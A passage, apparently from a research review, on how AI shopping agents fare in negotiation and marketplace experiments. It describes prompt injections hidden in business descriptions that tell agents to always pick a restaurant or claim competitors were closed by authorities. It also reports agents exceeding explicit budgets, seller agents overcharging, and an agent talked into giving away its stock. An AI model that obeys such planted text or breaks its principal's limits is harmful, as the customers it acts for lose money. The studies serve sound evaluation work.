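Qwen 7B exceeded its budget in 11.8 percent of negotiations, GPT-3.5 in 6.3 percent and Qwen 14B in 4.8 percent. The other six models did so in 3 percent or fewer. All the overruns happened at the three budgets below the retail price, where the rates were about 20 percent for Qwen 7B and 10 percent for GPT-3.5. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone but whose agent bought it for $900.

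OpenAI's o3 was the best negotiator overall but exceeded its budget in 2.7 percent of negotiations. GPT-4o mini had the lowest rate, 0.4 percent, though it also reached fewer deals than most models.

Some buyers paid more than the retail price when their budgets allowed it, often after the seller had asked for their budget and they had revealed it. GPT-4.1, o4-mini, o3 and the two DeepSeek models never paid more than retail. Buyers also got smaller discounts as their budgets grew, and the largest and smallest average discounts differed by almost 9 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to buyers settling as soon as a price fits the budget. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price needs a discount to stay within budget.

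### False claims and first offers

A seller can also win a sale by deceiving the buyer's agent. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) simulates a market where customers' agents search for restaurants or building contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' agents and pay for an order. Each customer wants particular items and features, such as outdoor seating. An order that meets every requirement is worth twice the items' average price to the customer, and any other order is worth nothing. If a meal costs $20 on average, a customer who pays $18 for it comes out $22 ahead at a suitable restaurant but loses $18 at one without the outdoor seating they wanted.

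The researchers compared honest business descriptions with five kinds of manipulation. Three resembled advertising aimed at people: invented awards, invented reviews, and warnings that competitors could give customers food poisoning. The other two were prompt injections, where the description includes text written to look like an instruction to the agent. One told agents to always choose the restaurant, and the other announced an emergency and claimed that the authorities had closed or were investigating the restaurant's competitors.

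Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these manipulation attempts. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted them well, although Gemini made an average of 1.6 out of 3 possible payments to a dishonest restaurant that used the emergency message. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much more vulnerable. Prompt injections often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business, and the two small models also paid more to businesses with invented awards or reviews.

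Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, accepting it in 60 to 100 percent of cases and almost never accepting the third. GPT-4.1 showed the weakest preference when hiring contractors, but it still chose the first offer 60 percent of the time and the third 13 percent. In some conditions GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 always took the first offer, so Sonnet, the hardest model to deceive, was also among the least likely to compare prices.

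Bansal and colleagues used three identical businesses to test whether agents favoured the top search result. If the offers were also identical, customers lost nothing when their agents took the first one. Another experiment comes closer to measuring a loss. When agents saw 100 search results instead of three, their customers' total benefit fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers think a longer list leads agents to contact more unsuitable businesses and then accept a poor offer that arrives early. They did not test this explanation, and most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw.

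Delegating to agents can leave customers better off. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated markets where sellers, like mechanics, know better than customers what the customers need. Whether the seller agents cheated depended on their goal, and the rates of overcharging and inadequate service were close to either zero or 100 percent. Even so, customers nearly always did better than people had in similar experiments, largely because competition between the agents pushed prices down.

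### Three causes of a bad deal

An agent that pays $90 for a bicycle the seller would have sold for $60 may lack skill or be too willing to please, as in the controlled negotiations. It may also be easy to manipulate, and have believed the seller's false claim that someone else had offered $85. The table shows which of these causes each study can identify.

| Study | Weaker model | Manipulable model | Too willing to please |
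|---|---|---|---|
| *Project Deal* | Shows the total effect of changing the model | Not tested | Not isolated |
| *The Automated but Risky Game* | Shows the total effect, and counts broken limits | Not isolated | Not isolated |
| *Magentic Marketplace* | Compares models on the same tasks | Tested against honest descriptions | Not isolated |

Random assignment makes *Project Deal* good evidence that the choice of model changes the price. But Opus and Haiku may differ in how well they value an item, how readily they accept a claim and how easily they concede, and the price difference combines all of these. The same is true of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-3.5. It is more informative when an agent exceeds its budget, because the agent has failed to follow an explicit limit, but this still doesn't show whether it misread the number or gave in to the seller.

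Researchers can isolate the effect of manipulation by giving the same agent an honest description and a dishonest one. The preference for first offers is harder to interpret, because an agent might accept quickly either to please the seller or because it treats the first adequate offer as the end of its task.

Anecdotes from real shops are similarly ambiguous. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes how Wall Street Journal journalists talked an agent in their newsroom into giving away its entire stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. The agent may have been deceived, or it may have been too compliant. When Claude ran a small shop for Anthropic's staff, it passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. Eagerness to please cannot explain that mistake, because accepting would have pleased the customer and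 made the shop a profit.

To isolate willingness to please, researchers could keep the model, the item and the seller's offers the same and change only who benefits from a high price. They would tell the agent in half of the trials that the seller is a person hoping for a good price, and in the other half that the seller is an automated clearance system whose owner doesn't mind what the price is. If the agent paid more to the person, its concessions would come from concern for the other side rather than a lack of skill.
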